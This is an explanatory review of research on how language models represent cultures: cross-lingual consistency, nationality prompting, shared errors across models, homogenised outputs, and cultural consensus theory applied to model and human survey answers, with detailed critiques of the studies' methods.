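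Some questions have both a universal part and a local part. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes two approaches in medical research. One treats medical knowledge as independent of language, so any difference between answers is a failure. The other accounts for differences between countries in health systems and patients' expectations. For example, a safe dose should not change when a patient switches from German to Turkish, but advice on whom to call may need to change.

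A user's nationality does not always determine the right answer either. A British student in Madrid who asks in Spanish where to buy cold medicine needs to know about Spanish pharmacies. Resck and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by telling the model to follow the stated country's practices, but real users seldom give such explicit instructions.

#### Language or an explicit instruction

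Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, compared two ways of steering a model towards a culture, changing the prompt's language and naming a nationality. They asked ten models 63 survey questions about values in 11 languages, each matched with a country. One version changed only the language and asked for the perspective of a human. Another kept the prompt in English and asked for the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person. A third combined the local language with the nationality.

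In the preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), changing the language moved the answers about as much as stating a nationality in English. On the World Values Survey questions, the standard deviation between countries averaged 16 per cent of the mean answer when only the language changed and 18 per cent when only the nationality did. The figure for human answers was 21 per cent. The team ran each prompt up to 12 times, and an average of 87 per cent of the replies matched the most common one, so random variation between runs cannot explain most of these differences.

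However, stating a nationality brought the models' answers closer to people's answers than changing the language did. One of the surveys scores countries on individualism, or how far people put themselves before their group. The models' scores had an average correlation with the human scores of 0.36 when only the language changed, 0.78 when the nationality was stated in English, and 0.59 when it was stated in the local language. Over all the questions, adding the local language to a stated nationality did not improve the answers further.

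Neither changing the language of the prompt nor naming a nationality in an English prompt made the models' answers vary as much as people's. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the standard deviation between countries was 59 per cent of the mean for people, 10 per cent for models when only the language changed and 29 per cent for models when the English prompt named a nationality. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

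Stating a nationality can also encourage stereotypes. When asked about an ideal job from a Dutch person's perspective, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro described organising bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama's answers as a Russian sometimes began with "Comrade". Veselovsky and colleagues found a milder effect in short stories. A model's stories were more similar to one another and more stereotypical when the prompt gave the user's country than when only the language suggested it.

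These models are from 2023 and 2024. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. Naming a country often changed their answers substantially compared with using its language alone, but did not always bring them closer to the answers of people who live there.

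## Whether different models agree about the same cultures

A model that answers consistently in every language may still disagree with other models. For example, one model might always answer that British preschoolers snack on toast, while another always answers crisps. Two models can also agree with each other in every language without either being consistent across languages, as when both answer Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish.

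Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so they can pick up the same facts and mistakes. This shared text is probably one reason three models name Alan Turing in 96 per cent of their answers about great computer scientists.

### Strong and weak on the same countries

The 5,378 questions in *CultureForest* draw on the Cultural Atlas, a reference site with expert-checked descriptions of customs. Each question is based on three norms. In one question, a young Afghan man at an engagement party in Kabul wants to greet his female cousin. Under the three norms, he should use his right hand, avoid touching her in front of people he hardly knows, and not wink. Three of the four options break one norm each. In the fourth, he keeps his distance, puts his right hand on his chest and greets her with a smile.

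In the easy version, the model picks an option, and leading models score above 90 per cent. In the medium version, it judges each option separately and gets credit only if all four judgments are right. In the hard version, it writes its own answer, and a small verifier model classifies whether the answer follows each norm, breaks it or does neither.

The researchers then rank the 53 countries and regions by each model's score and compare the rankings. If ρ is the Spearman correlation between two models' rankings, then

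Consensus = the average of ρ over all pairs of models

Polarization = the highest ρ of any pair − the lowest ρ of any pair

Consensus is 1 if every model ranks the places identically. Polarization depends on only two pairs, so one unusual model can greatly increase it.

| Category | Consensus, medium | Consensus, free answers | Polarization, medium | Polarization, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
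| Etiquette | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Naming | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Communication | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Business culture | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Greetings | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Dates of significance | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Religion | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Family | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

In the medium version, the models' rankings agree most on etiquette and least on family, religion and dates of significance. *CultureForest* attributes this to etiquette being more standardised and the other three depending more on local social structures, beliefs and calendars. Meta's Llama 4 Scout is a clear outlier. Without it, any two models' rankings, averaged over the categories, have a correlation between 0.52 and 0.76. In free answers, consensus is above 0.8 in every category, and family moves from last place to first.

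These correlations compare performance rankings. Suppose one model scores 80 on Japan, 60 on Egypt and 40 on Peru, and another scores 50, 30 and 10. Their rankings are identical, even if the two models give different wrong answers to every question about Peru that both miss. High consensus means that the models are strong and weak on the same countries, not that they give the same answers. This still matters to users because someone whose country one model handles badly will probably get no better answers from another. The gaps between places are also large. OpenAI's o3 did best on free answers, but it scored 72 points lower on its worst place than on its best, on a scale from −100 to 100.

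*CultureForest* suggests that free writing brings out what the models have in common. The scoring may also make the models look more alike, because one verifier marks all their answers. The verifier matched human judgments on 81 to 86 per cent of answers from models it had not trained on. If it makes more mistakes about some countries than others, it shifts every model's ranking in the same direction.

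The models also rarely broke a norm. In 25 to 56 per cent of cases, their answers neither followed nor broke it, so the score depends mostly on whether an answer mentions each norm. A sensible answer to the Kabul question might never mention winking. A country whose questions test such details would tend to rank low for every model, however much the models knew about it.

The medium scores are probably noisier. Each place has only about 13 questions per category, so a single question can move its score by 8 points. Such random movement lowers the correlations, so some of the apparent disagreement about family and religion may be noise.

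### Shared errors about what matters to people

Two models can be equally wrong about a country but make different mistakes. To test whether models make the same ones, *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people from nine countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. A survey had asked people which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. A model sorted the replies into eleven subjects, such as cuisine, sport and architecture, to give each subject's share of the total replies for each country.

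The team then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku about the same countries, running 85 prompts five times each to get 425 texts per country from each model. They calculated each subject's share of the mentions and defined a model's error as its share minus the human share. Across all countries and subjects, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.968 and 0.977. The team concludes that switching from one leading model to another would do almost nothing to correct the misrepresentation.

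That conclusion is stronger than the correlations can support, because the calculation subtracts the same human figures from every model's. Let h be the human shares and a and b the shares for two models, so that the errors are a − h and b − h. If a, b and h are all unrelated, and a and b vary equally, then

correlation between the errors = Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(a))

The human shares have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across the eleven subjects, mainly because architecture and physical spaces received 45 per cent of the total on average. If each model's shares had a standard deviation of only 2 points around an even split, the errors would correlate at 144/(144 + 4), or 0.97, even if the two models favoured entirely different subjects.

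The models' shares were probably fairly even, since MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues describe the texts as balanced and encyclopedic. Correlating the models' shares directly with one another would avoid the problem.

The evenness may also come from the task. People named what mattered most to them, sometimes in two words, such as "Berlin wall". The models were asked, for example, to tell everything they knew about a country, and the team counted every subject they mentioned. A person who tried to cover everything would also have produced a more even list.

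GPT-4o and Claude matched people less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no such trend. When the team compared errors by subject, the correlation averaged 0.82 but was only 0.35 for events such as festivals and weddings.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* gives better evidence of a shared error, because it compares models' estimates with people's own ratings. Its four models estimated how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday scenarios, and they made the societies look too similar. They did better on some behaviours, especially kissing and flirting.

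### Similar answers to open questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examines whether different models write similar things, which neither of the previous comparisons does. It uses 100 open-ended requests in English, based on real conversations with chatbots. Most of the requests are not about particular cultures. In the main comparison, 25 models each answered every request 50 times.

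The team converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the model's repeated answers had an average similarity to each other above 0.8. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river.

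Jiang and colleagues call this the "Artificial Hivemind" effect. For reference, they report that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, though they note that this is not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they would score higher even if they expressed different ideas.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took answers from the original experiment and paired those that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original experiment passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

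The finding that models compare time to a river does not depend on embeddings. The comparison appeared in 90 per cent of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, and in 81 per cent of answers from 15 other models, most of them newer. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

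### The same proverb in different languages

In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) looked for the same convergence in cultural material. They gave four small open models (versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi) 414 proverbs and asked for a story of 120 to 200 words about each. The models received each proverb in its original English or Arabic and then in translation, with 15 languages in all. They wrote about 13,000 stories.

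The average similarity between different models' stories ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. Given proverbs in the original language, Phi and Qwen wrote stories about as similar to each other (0.88) as Llama's stories from original proverbs were to its stories from translations (0.87). Alshaalan and colleagues conclude that the models share an abstract understanding of each proverb that persists after translation.

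The characters and settings changed much more. For "More haste, less speed", a model wrote about Mia, who rushes to a job interview and forgets her CV. For the Italian equivalent, it wrote about Samantha, who copes with a busy café by staying calm. These changes did not necessarily bring a story closer to the culture of the language. For "Ignorance is bliss", the English story was about a technology entrepreneur called Maya, and the Portuguese story was about an artist in Tokyo called Kaito.

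The stories did not always keep the proverb's lesson, even in the examples chosen to show that they do. The Arabic proverb "The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on" is about persevering despite distractions. In the story from the Arabic original, Ahmed rescues a puppy in the desert and learns that unexpected companions can help people reach their goals. Only the story from the German translation, in which a writer keeps working, is about perseverance.

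Of 500 pairs of very similar stories, 96 per cent differed in who acts and who is acted upon, and 69 per cent in who holds power. The team selected the pairs using a score that favoured such differences, so these figures do not show how common the differences are.

The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. The main prompt asked for a "culturally neutral" story ending with a one-sentence moral, which would make any writer's stories more alike. With a freer prompt, similarity fell slightly, but the pattern stayed the same. A more serious problem is that Alshaalan and colleagues do not report how similar stories about different proverbs are. A score of 0.78 would mean little if two unrelated short stories with morals typically scored 0.75.

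### What a second model's agreement is worth

Whether agreement between models is a sign that an answer is right, as people often assume, depends on how often the models would agree if they were wrong.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model answers 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right on 49 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3 per cent. When they agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right on 65 per cent and both wrong on 25 per cent. If they choose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of those shared failures, they give the same wrong answer on 15 per cent of all questions. The answer they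 agree on is then right 81 per cent of the time, not much better than the 70 per cent for one model alone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One likely cause is shared training text. Another is that some wrong options are tempting, and these might mislead people just as often.

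Models can choose the same wrong answer even more often when the questions are about one country. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

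effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. With that correlation, a hundred models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The models' majority vote was right on 72 per cent of all the questions, rising to 90.9 per cent when all nine agreed. Nine independent voters who all agreed would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

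Agreement between models works better as a check in some fields than in others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had models from different families solve reasoning problems separately and chose the most common answer. On mathematics competition problems, this method picked the right answer up to 20 percentage points more often than older methods. A hard calculation can go wrong in many ways, so models that make different mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong number.

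None of these tests covered everyday culture, where a stereotype can suggest one obvious wrong answer. GPT-4, for example, tends to answer food questions about West Java with seblak. If several models did the same, they might all be relying on the same food articles, and adding another model trained on them would reveal little about what people there eat.

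## Comparing the models' consensus with that of human survey respondents

Anthropologists often ask questions that have no answer key, such as which illnesses a town's residents consider contagious, without knowing which informants know the subject well. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed that under certain conditions the agreement between informants is enough to estimate both the answers and how much each informant knows. Their method was the original form of cultural consensus theory, and researchers have since used it to compare the agreement among language models with the agreement among people.

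### Estimating knowledge from agreement

People who know a subject tend to give the same answers, while people who are guessing agree only by chance. In a quiz about tennis, for example, players would agree more often than people who have never played.

Romney and colleagues assume that each question has one culturally correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the group, that people answer independently, and that all the questions are equally difficult for any given person.

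That likelihood is the person's competence, D. Someone who doesn't know an answer picks at random from the L options. Two people, i and j, both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, and in that case they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and the guess matches the other person's answer with probability 1/L. The expected match rate is therefore

m = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

For questions with two options, such as true or false, this becomes

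DᵢDⱼ = 2m − 1

Suppose Ana and Ben give the same answer to 86 per cent of the questions, Ana and Carla to 77 per cent, and Ben and Carla to 74 per cent. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by Ben and Carla's gives the square of Ana's competence, 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. Ana's competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Ben's 0.8 and Carla's 0.6, and the calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers.

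The competences then help to recover the answers. On true-or-false questions, each person's vote has a weight of

ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]

This comes to 2.94 for Ana, 2.20 for Ben and 1.39 for Carla. If Ana answers "true" and the other two answer "false", "false" wins by 3.58 to 2.94, with a probability of 65 per cent. If Carla's competence were only 0.3, "true" would win.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences they estimated from the students' agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from the correct answers. The method recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers, and it still recovered 37 with only four students, two of whom knew little.

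The one answer the method got wrong with all 41 students was about the film *Spartacus*. Most of them wrongly believed that its star was called Burton, so the method returned that as the correct answer. This is usually no problem for an anthropologist, who wants to find out what a group believes. But it means that competence measures how closely someone agrees with the group, which may be wrong. If most of the models in a group repeated the same stereotype, the ones that did so most reliably would have the highest competence.

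### One shared culture or several

With three people, there are three pairwise match rates and three unknown competences, so the equations usually have an exact solution. The 41 students had 820 match rates but only 41 competences, so no solution could fit every rate exactly. How well the best solution fits shows whether the group shares one answer key.

To find that solution, researchers put the corrected match rates in a square table with a row and a column for each person. They use factor analysis to look for a few patterns that account for the numbers in the table. If people share one answer key, a single pattern should account for nearly everything except noise. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much it accounts for.

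Romney and colleagues looked for a first eigenvalue several times as large as the second and a positive value for every person on the first pattern. The students' first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5.

Their data from a town in Guatemala include a clear pass and a clear failure. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69 per cent of the variation and the second for 8 per cent. Average competence was 0.82. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the first two patterns accounted for 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 people had negative values. These people did not share one set of answers about the hot-cold distinction, which many writers had treated as a shared belief in Latin America.

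Many researchers now accept a ratio of 3 or more as evidence of one shared culture. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* (2026) used this threshold for its whole sample and for urban and rural residents separately.

The threshold is a convention, and there are other ways to check the fit. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, proposed measuring how much better the model predicts people's answers than guessing does. *Do People Agree on What Makes One Feel Loved?* used the fitted model to generate several hundred artificial sets of answers and checked whether their eigenvalues resembled those of the real answers.

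A low ratio can have different causes. If half of a group follows one answer key and half follows an unrelated one, the first two eigenvalues will be about equal, even if the members of each half agree perfectly with each other. Later versions of the theory allow for this by sorting respondents into groups and estimating a separate answer key for each. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) built on one of these versions. The model in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) does not fix the number of groups in advance. It also uses numerical representations from neural networks to predict each group's beliefs about things that nobody in the survey rated.

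### Recognising shared knowledge in speech

An early experiment with language models used the theory's central idea but not its equations. In *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus*, Domanski, Rudinger and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a listener can tell from a short speech sample which strangers share the same knowledge.

In recordings made at a language museum in Washington, D.C., visitors spent 30 to 60 seconds explaining what sports are. Some had described themselves as knowing a lot about sports (experts) and others as knowing little (novices). In each of 42 trials, a participant read one transcript from an expert and one from a novice, then decided which speaker a third person resembled more. The participants were 64 people recruited online and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

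GPT-4 was right 58 per cent of the time, people 54 per cent and GPT-3.5 50 per cent. Guessing would have been right half the time, so GPT-4 and people did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to do well or badly on the same trials, with a correlation of 0.61.

People who knew more about sports were no better at this, although the theory implies they should be. Domanski and colleagues suggest that sports fans may belong to several subcultures with different knowledge. A minute of speech may also reveal too little. The paper is inconsistent about which speakers were easier to place. Its abstract reports that GPT-4 and people did better when the third speaker was an expert, but in the results GPT-4 did better with novices and people did equally well with both.

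### Sixty simulated respondents

Pothugunta and Lalor instead treated the models as survey respondents. They took human answers from the World Values Survey for ten countries and divided the 146 questions into 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption. For each country, they gave the same questions to ten models using six prompts each, which produced 60 simulated respondents. The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, five of Qwen and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

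Many of the survey's questions use scales from 1 to 4 or 1 to 10, where an exact match is too strict a test of agreement. Pothugunta and Lalor therefore used the correlation between two respondents' answers instead of the match rate. The drawback is that two people can have a perfect correlation of 1 without ever giving the same answer, as when one answers 1, 2, 1, 3 and the other answers 2, 3, 2, 4.

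They then ran a factor analysis on the correlations and used each respondent's value on the first factor to measure competence. The group's consensus answer to a question is the average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence.

The formula ignores minus signs, so someone whose answers are the opposite of the group's can get a high competence score and a large weight in the consensus. In the original method, negative values are a sign that the group may not share one answer key, as with the hot and cold medicines.

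In one analysis, Pothugunta and Lalor pooled the simulated and human respondents and calculated everyone's competence together. People had the highest average competence in five domains, including happiness, migration and social values, but certain models scored above the average person in some of the others. As Pothugunta and Lalor point out, this doesn't mean those models understood the culture better. A respondent who always gives the typical answer will score above most real people, who have some untypical views.

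In the main analysis, they calculated the consensus separately for people and models and compared the two using two measures:

consensus consistency = questions with the same rounded consensus answer / all questions

difference in variance explained = models' share − people's share

The share in the second formula is the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. A positive difference means the models agree with one another more than people do.

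Pothugunta and Lalor classified Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands as single-culture countries, and the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru as multi-culture countries. They based this on the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups, which ranges from 1 per cent in Japan to 66 per cent in Peru. The table gives the averages for each group of countries.

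| Domain | Consistency, multi-culture | Consistency, single-culture | Variance difference, multi-culture | Variance difference, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Corruption | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Social values and stereotypes | 0.61 | 0.63 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Security | 0.77 | 0.37 | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| Trust and membership of organisations | 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
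| Migration | 0.25 | 0.65 | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Political participation | 0.49 | 0.41 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 | 0.48 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Ethical values | 0.34 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| Political regimes | 0.24 | 0.49 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Economic values | 0.28 | 0.32 | +0.14 | +0.08 |

In one of three patterns Pothugunta and Lalor describe, the models' consensus on corruption and religion mostly matches people's, but the models agree with one another more strongly than people do. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation, a form of homogenisation in which the models' answers are more uniform than those of the people they represent.

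The models converge on answers about science and technology that mostly differ from people's, with a consistency of 0.36 in multi-culture countries and 0.48 in single-culture ones. They show the same pattern on economic values.

On happiness in single-culture countries, consistency is 0.36 and the models agree with one another much less than people do. Pothugunta and Lalor conclude that the models fail to form a coherent consensus, but the difference in agreement alone can't establish this. If the first pattern explained 90 per cent of the variance among people and 59 per cent among the models, the difference would be −0.31, yet the models would still have a fairly strong consensus. On ethical values, consistency is also low and the models agree less than people do in both groups of countries.

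### Different questions for people and models

Survey respondents reported their own views and experiences. In five of the six prompts, the models had to predict how "someone from" a country would answer, or give a culturally appropriate answer for such a person. In the sixth, the model had to respond as a citizen. A model with perfect knowledge of the Netherlands might therefore give the most common Dutch answer every time, which would make the simulated respondents look far more uniform than real Dutch people. A fairer comparison would also have people predict what others in their country would say.

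Because of this difference, the positive numbers in the table are weaker evidence for homogenisation than they appear. The difference also raises a problem with using the theory for these questions at all, since a country has no shared answer key for whether a particular family has gone without food. Romney and colleagues designed the theory for shared beliefs and warned that personal preferences would need a different kind of model.

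Yet the sample questions for the happiness domain are of this kind. They cover how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter, or has felt unsafe from crime at home, and none is about how happy anyone is. A Dutch person who had gone hungry would get a low competence score for answering truthfully.

#### Too few questions

Pothugunta and Lalor list five sample questions each for happiness, corruption, and science and technology. These are probably the full sets, because five questions in five countries would give 25 comparisons per domain, and the published consistency scores for all three domains are multiples of 1/25, or 0.04. The happiness score of 0.36 would then mean that the two consensus answers matched in nine of the 25 comparisons.

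Susan Weller, one of the theory's creators, later advised using at least twenty questions, according to Lehigh University's *N of questions*, a set of teaching slides. With fewer, the estimate of how much two people agree is unstable. If two people answer five questions at random, the correlation between their answers has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a correlation of 0.6 would not be unusual. With twenty questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.23.

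Using few questions also makes any group look more united. The correlations depend only on how each answer differs from the respondent's own average, so five questions give only four independent numbers per respondent. The correlations can therefore contain at most four patterns, and the largest must explain at least a quarter of the variance, even if everyone answers at random.

#### Scales and rounding

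Some of the gap between 0.80 for corruption and 0.36 for science may come from the scales, which have four points for the corruption questions and ten for the science questions. Two answers picked at random would match 25 per cent of the time on a four-point scale and 10 per cent of the time on a ten-point scale. In practice, averages rarely fall near the ends of a scale. If the averages on a four-point scale always rounded to 2 or 3, about half would match by chance.

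Rounding makes some of the comparisons arbitrary. If people average 6.4 and the models 6.6, the answers count as different, but 5.6 and 6.4, which are further apart, count as the same. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that their rounding method is a shortcut and that a formal model for ordered scales exists. Reporting the average distance between the two consensus answers, as a share of the scale, would avoid both problems.

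#### Repeated respondents

The 60 simulated respondents are ten models answering six times each. Pothugunta and Lalor set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, so each model gave its most probable answer. Some of the prompts differ only in how they ask for a single number. One also tells the model not to explain its answer, and another puts the instruction in parentheses.

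Repeated answers can make the models look more united than people even when they aren't. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between any two people and between any two models, but each model gives identical answers to all six prompts. The first pattern then explains 30 per cent of the variance among a thousand people and 37 per cent among the 60 simulated respondents. The difference of 7 percentage points comes entirely from the repetition.

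With any other positive correlation, the same calculation gives a difference of less than 0.10. Half of the 18 positive differences in the table are below 0.10, so repetition could account for much of them. It can't explain the larger ones, such as +0.23 for corruption or +0.20 for science in multi-culture countries. The ten models are also not fully independent, since they share training text and tend to make the same mistakes.

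When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed each of the six prompts separately, the wording made some difference, but the domain and the type of country mattered more. They also analysed each model separately and found that larger models generally had a stronger consensus. In that analysis, though, the six respondents are one model answering six versions of a question, so their agreement mostly shows how little the wording affects the model.

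### Single-culture and multi-culture countries

Pothugunta and Lalor tested whether the results differed between the two groups of countries. Because they ran 12 tests on each measure, one per domain, some differences were likely to look significant by chance. They therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

No difference in consistency between multi-culture and single-culture countries was significant after correction. The largest was 0.40, for both security and migration, but with only five countries in each group, even gaps of this size are uncertain. The difference in variance explained was significant only for happiness, with values of −0.03 in multi-culture countries and −0.31 in single-culture ones (corrected p = 0.036). Security and political regimes were close to significant (corrected p = 0.093 for both).

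Wealth could explain the happiness result just as well as ethnic diversity. The single-culture group includes the rich countries Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, while four of the five multi-culture countries are middle-income. In a rich country, few people go without food or shelter, so those who report any hardship may mostly report feeling unsafe from crime. Their answers would then be high and low on the same questions, producing a strong human consensus that the models would fall short of.

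Many others in those countries probably answer "never" to all five questions. These answers do not vary, so their correlation with anyone else's is undefined. Pothugunta and Lalor note that the theory cannot be used to measure differences in competence when answers are uniform, but they do not explain how they treated such respondents. Comparing rich and poor countries with similar levels of ethnic diversity would help distinguish between the two explanations.

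The analysis also used the version of the theory that allows only one answer key per country. In Malaysia, for example, the main ethnic communities might each have a strong consensus of their own, but the analysis could not distinguish this from disagreement throughout the population. A version with several answer keys could, and it would also show which community's answers the models were closest to.

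### Applying the theory to everyday life

The World Values Survey covers values and institutions rather than food, clothes or music, so these results don't show whether models exaggerate agreement about everyday habits. The theory suits such topics well, and the Kiribati researchers used the AnthroTools software, as did Pothugunta and Lalor.

BLEnD's short-answer questions would be a good starting point, because people and models would both be describing the same shared habits. The format also helps, because guesses rarely coincide when people can write anything. When Romney and colleagues repeated their general knowledge test with fill-in-the-blank questions, each was as informative as about five true-or-false questions. However, the same people would need to answer many of the BLEnD questions so that researchers could compare them with one another.

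### A panel that passes too easily

A group of simulated people can pass the eigenvalue test because its members are nearly identical. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, built a panel of four personas for each of 20 countries. Three represented young, middle-aged and older people, and the fourth represented the whole population. The researchers used each panel to move a model's answers to moral dilemmas closer to those of people in that country.

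Each persona is a paragraph describing ten traits, such as religiosity and trust in strangers, based on averages from the World Values Survey. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, answered 310 dilemmas about whom to spare in a car crash using these personas. Dao-Sy and colleagues then treated the four personas as respondents and applied the consensus test.

All 20 panels passed with both models. The median ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second was 23.3 for the smaller model and 22.2 for the larger one, far above the threshold of 3. Among human respondents, the ratio was about 5 for the students' quiz and 9 for the questions about contagious diseases, although those groups were larger and answered different questions.

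Dao-Sy and colleagues used the test to check that the four personas had not become unrelated caricatures. It is suitable for that, but it can't show that the personas are as varied as real people. Four identical respondents would have a second eigenvalue of zero, so the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is highest when there is no variety.

The personas were very similar. The four American ones, for example, were all moderately religious, wary of strangers and rather happy. Apart from age, they differed only in how proud they were of their country and how strictly they judged contested moral issues. To see whether the personas in each panel were all giving the same answers, Dao-Sy and colleagues also counted how often the four disagreed. On average, they disagreed on 9 per cent of the dilemmas with the smaller model and 11 per cent with the larger one. For individual countries,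 the figure ranged from about 1 per cent to 33 per cent. Without answers from four real people of similar ages in each country, it is hard to say whether this is too little disagreement.

A strong consensus also does not show that the personas represent the right country. Dao-Sy and colleagues repeated the experiment with each country's profile replaced by another country's. The average error hardly changed for the smaller model, but rose for the larger one by about 4 per cent with a random profile and 5 per cent with the most distant profile. The correct profile gave better results in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries, depending on the model and the replacement.

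## Which countries a model treats as alike in food, religion and seven other domains

The eigenvalue analysis from cultural consensus theory also works on countries. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, covers eight models, 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency. Its researchers used each model's answers to work out which countries the model treats as alike. A model might correctly name the national dishes of Senegal and Mali without treating the two cuisines as similar. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes the experiments in more detail.

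### Knowing how much customs vary

The test builds on the idea of meta-cultural competence, the ability to recognise that cultures differ and to learn quickly about an unfamiliar one. Saha and colleagues argue that no model can cover every culture, but it can estimate how much the answer to a question tends to vary, and then prompt users for their background instead of assuming one.

Their example is driving. People drive on the right in about two-thirds of countries and on the left in the rest, but never on both sides in the same country. A model should therefore be uncertain when a question about driving names no country, and much less uncertain when it does. Entropy measures this uncertainty. If the model gives answer i a probability of pᵢ, then

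entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is 0.92 for a split of two-thirds to one-third, and 0 when the model is certain.

Saha and colleagues tried the idea on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, using 25 questions about everyday matters in China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty on only 24 per cent of the questions for Iran and 48 per cent for India and the United States. The model was barely sensitive to variation in food, colours and units of measurement. With so few questions, this was only a demonstration. The measure also doesn't show whether the model becomes more certain of the right answer.

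### From answers to a map of countries

In the ICML study, the researchers asked the model one question per domain about each country. They recorded the probability it gave to each item on a long list of possible answers, rather than having it write an answer. Two countries count as similar if the same answers are likely for both. Comparing every pair of countries gives a 170-by-170 table, which the researchers summarised with two scores.

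The first score, effective rank, counts the distinct patterns in the table. The usual formula uses the table's eigenvalues, one for each pattern. If pₖ is the k-th eigenvalue's share of their total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

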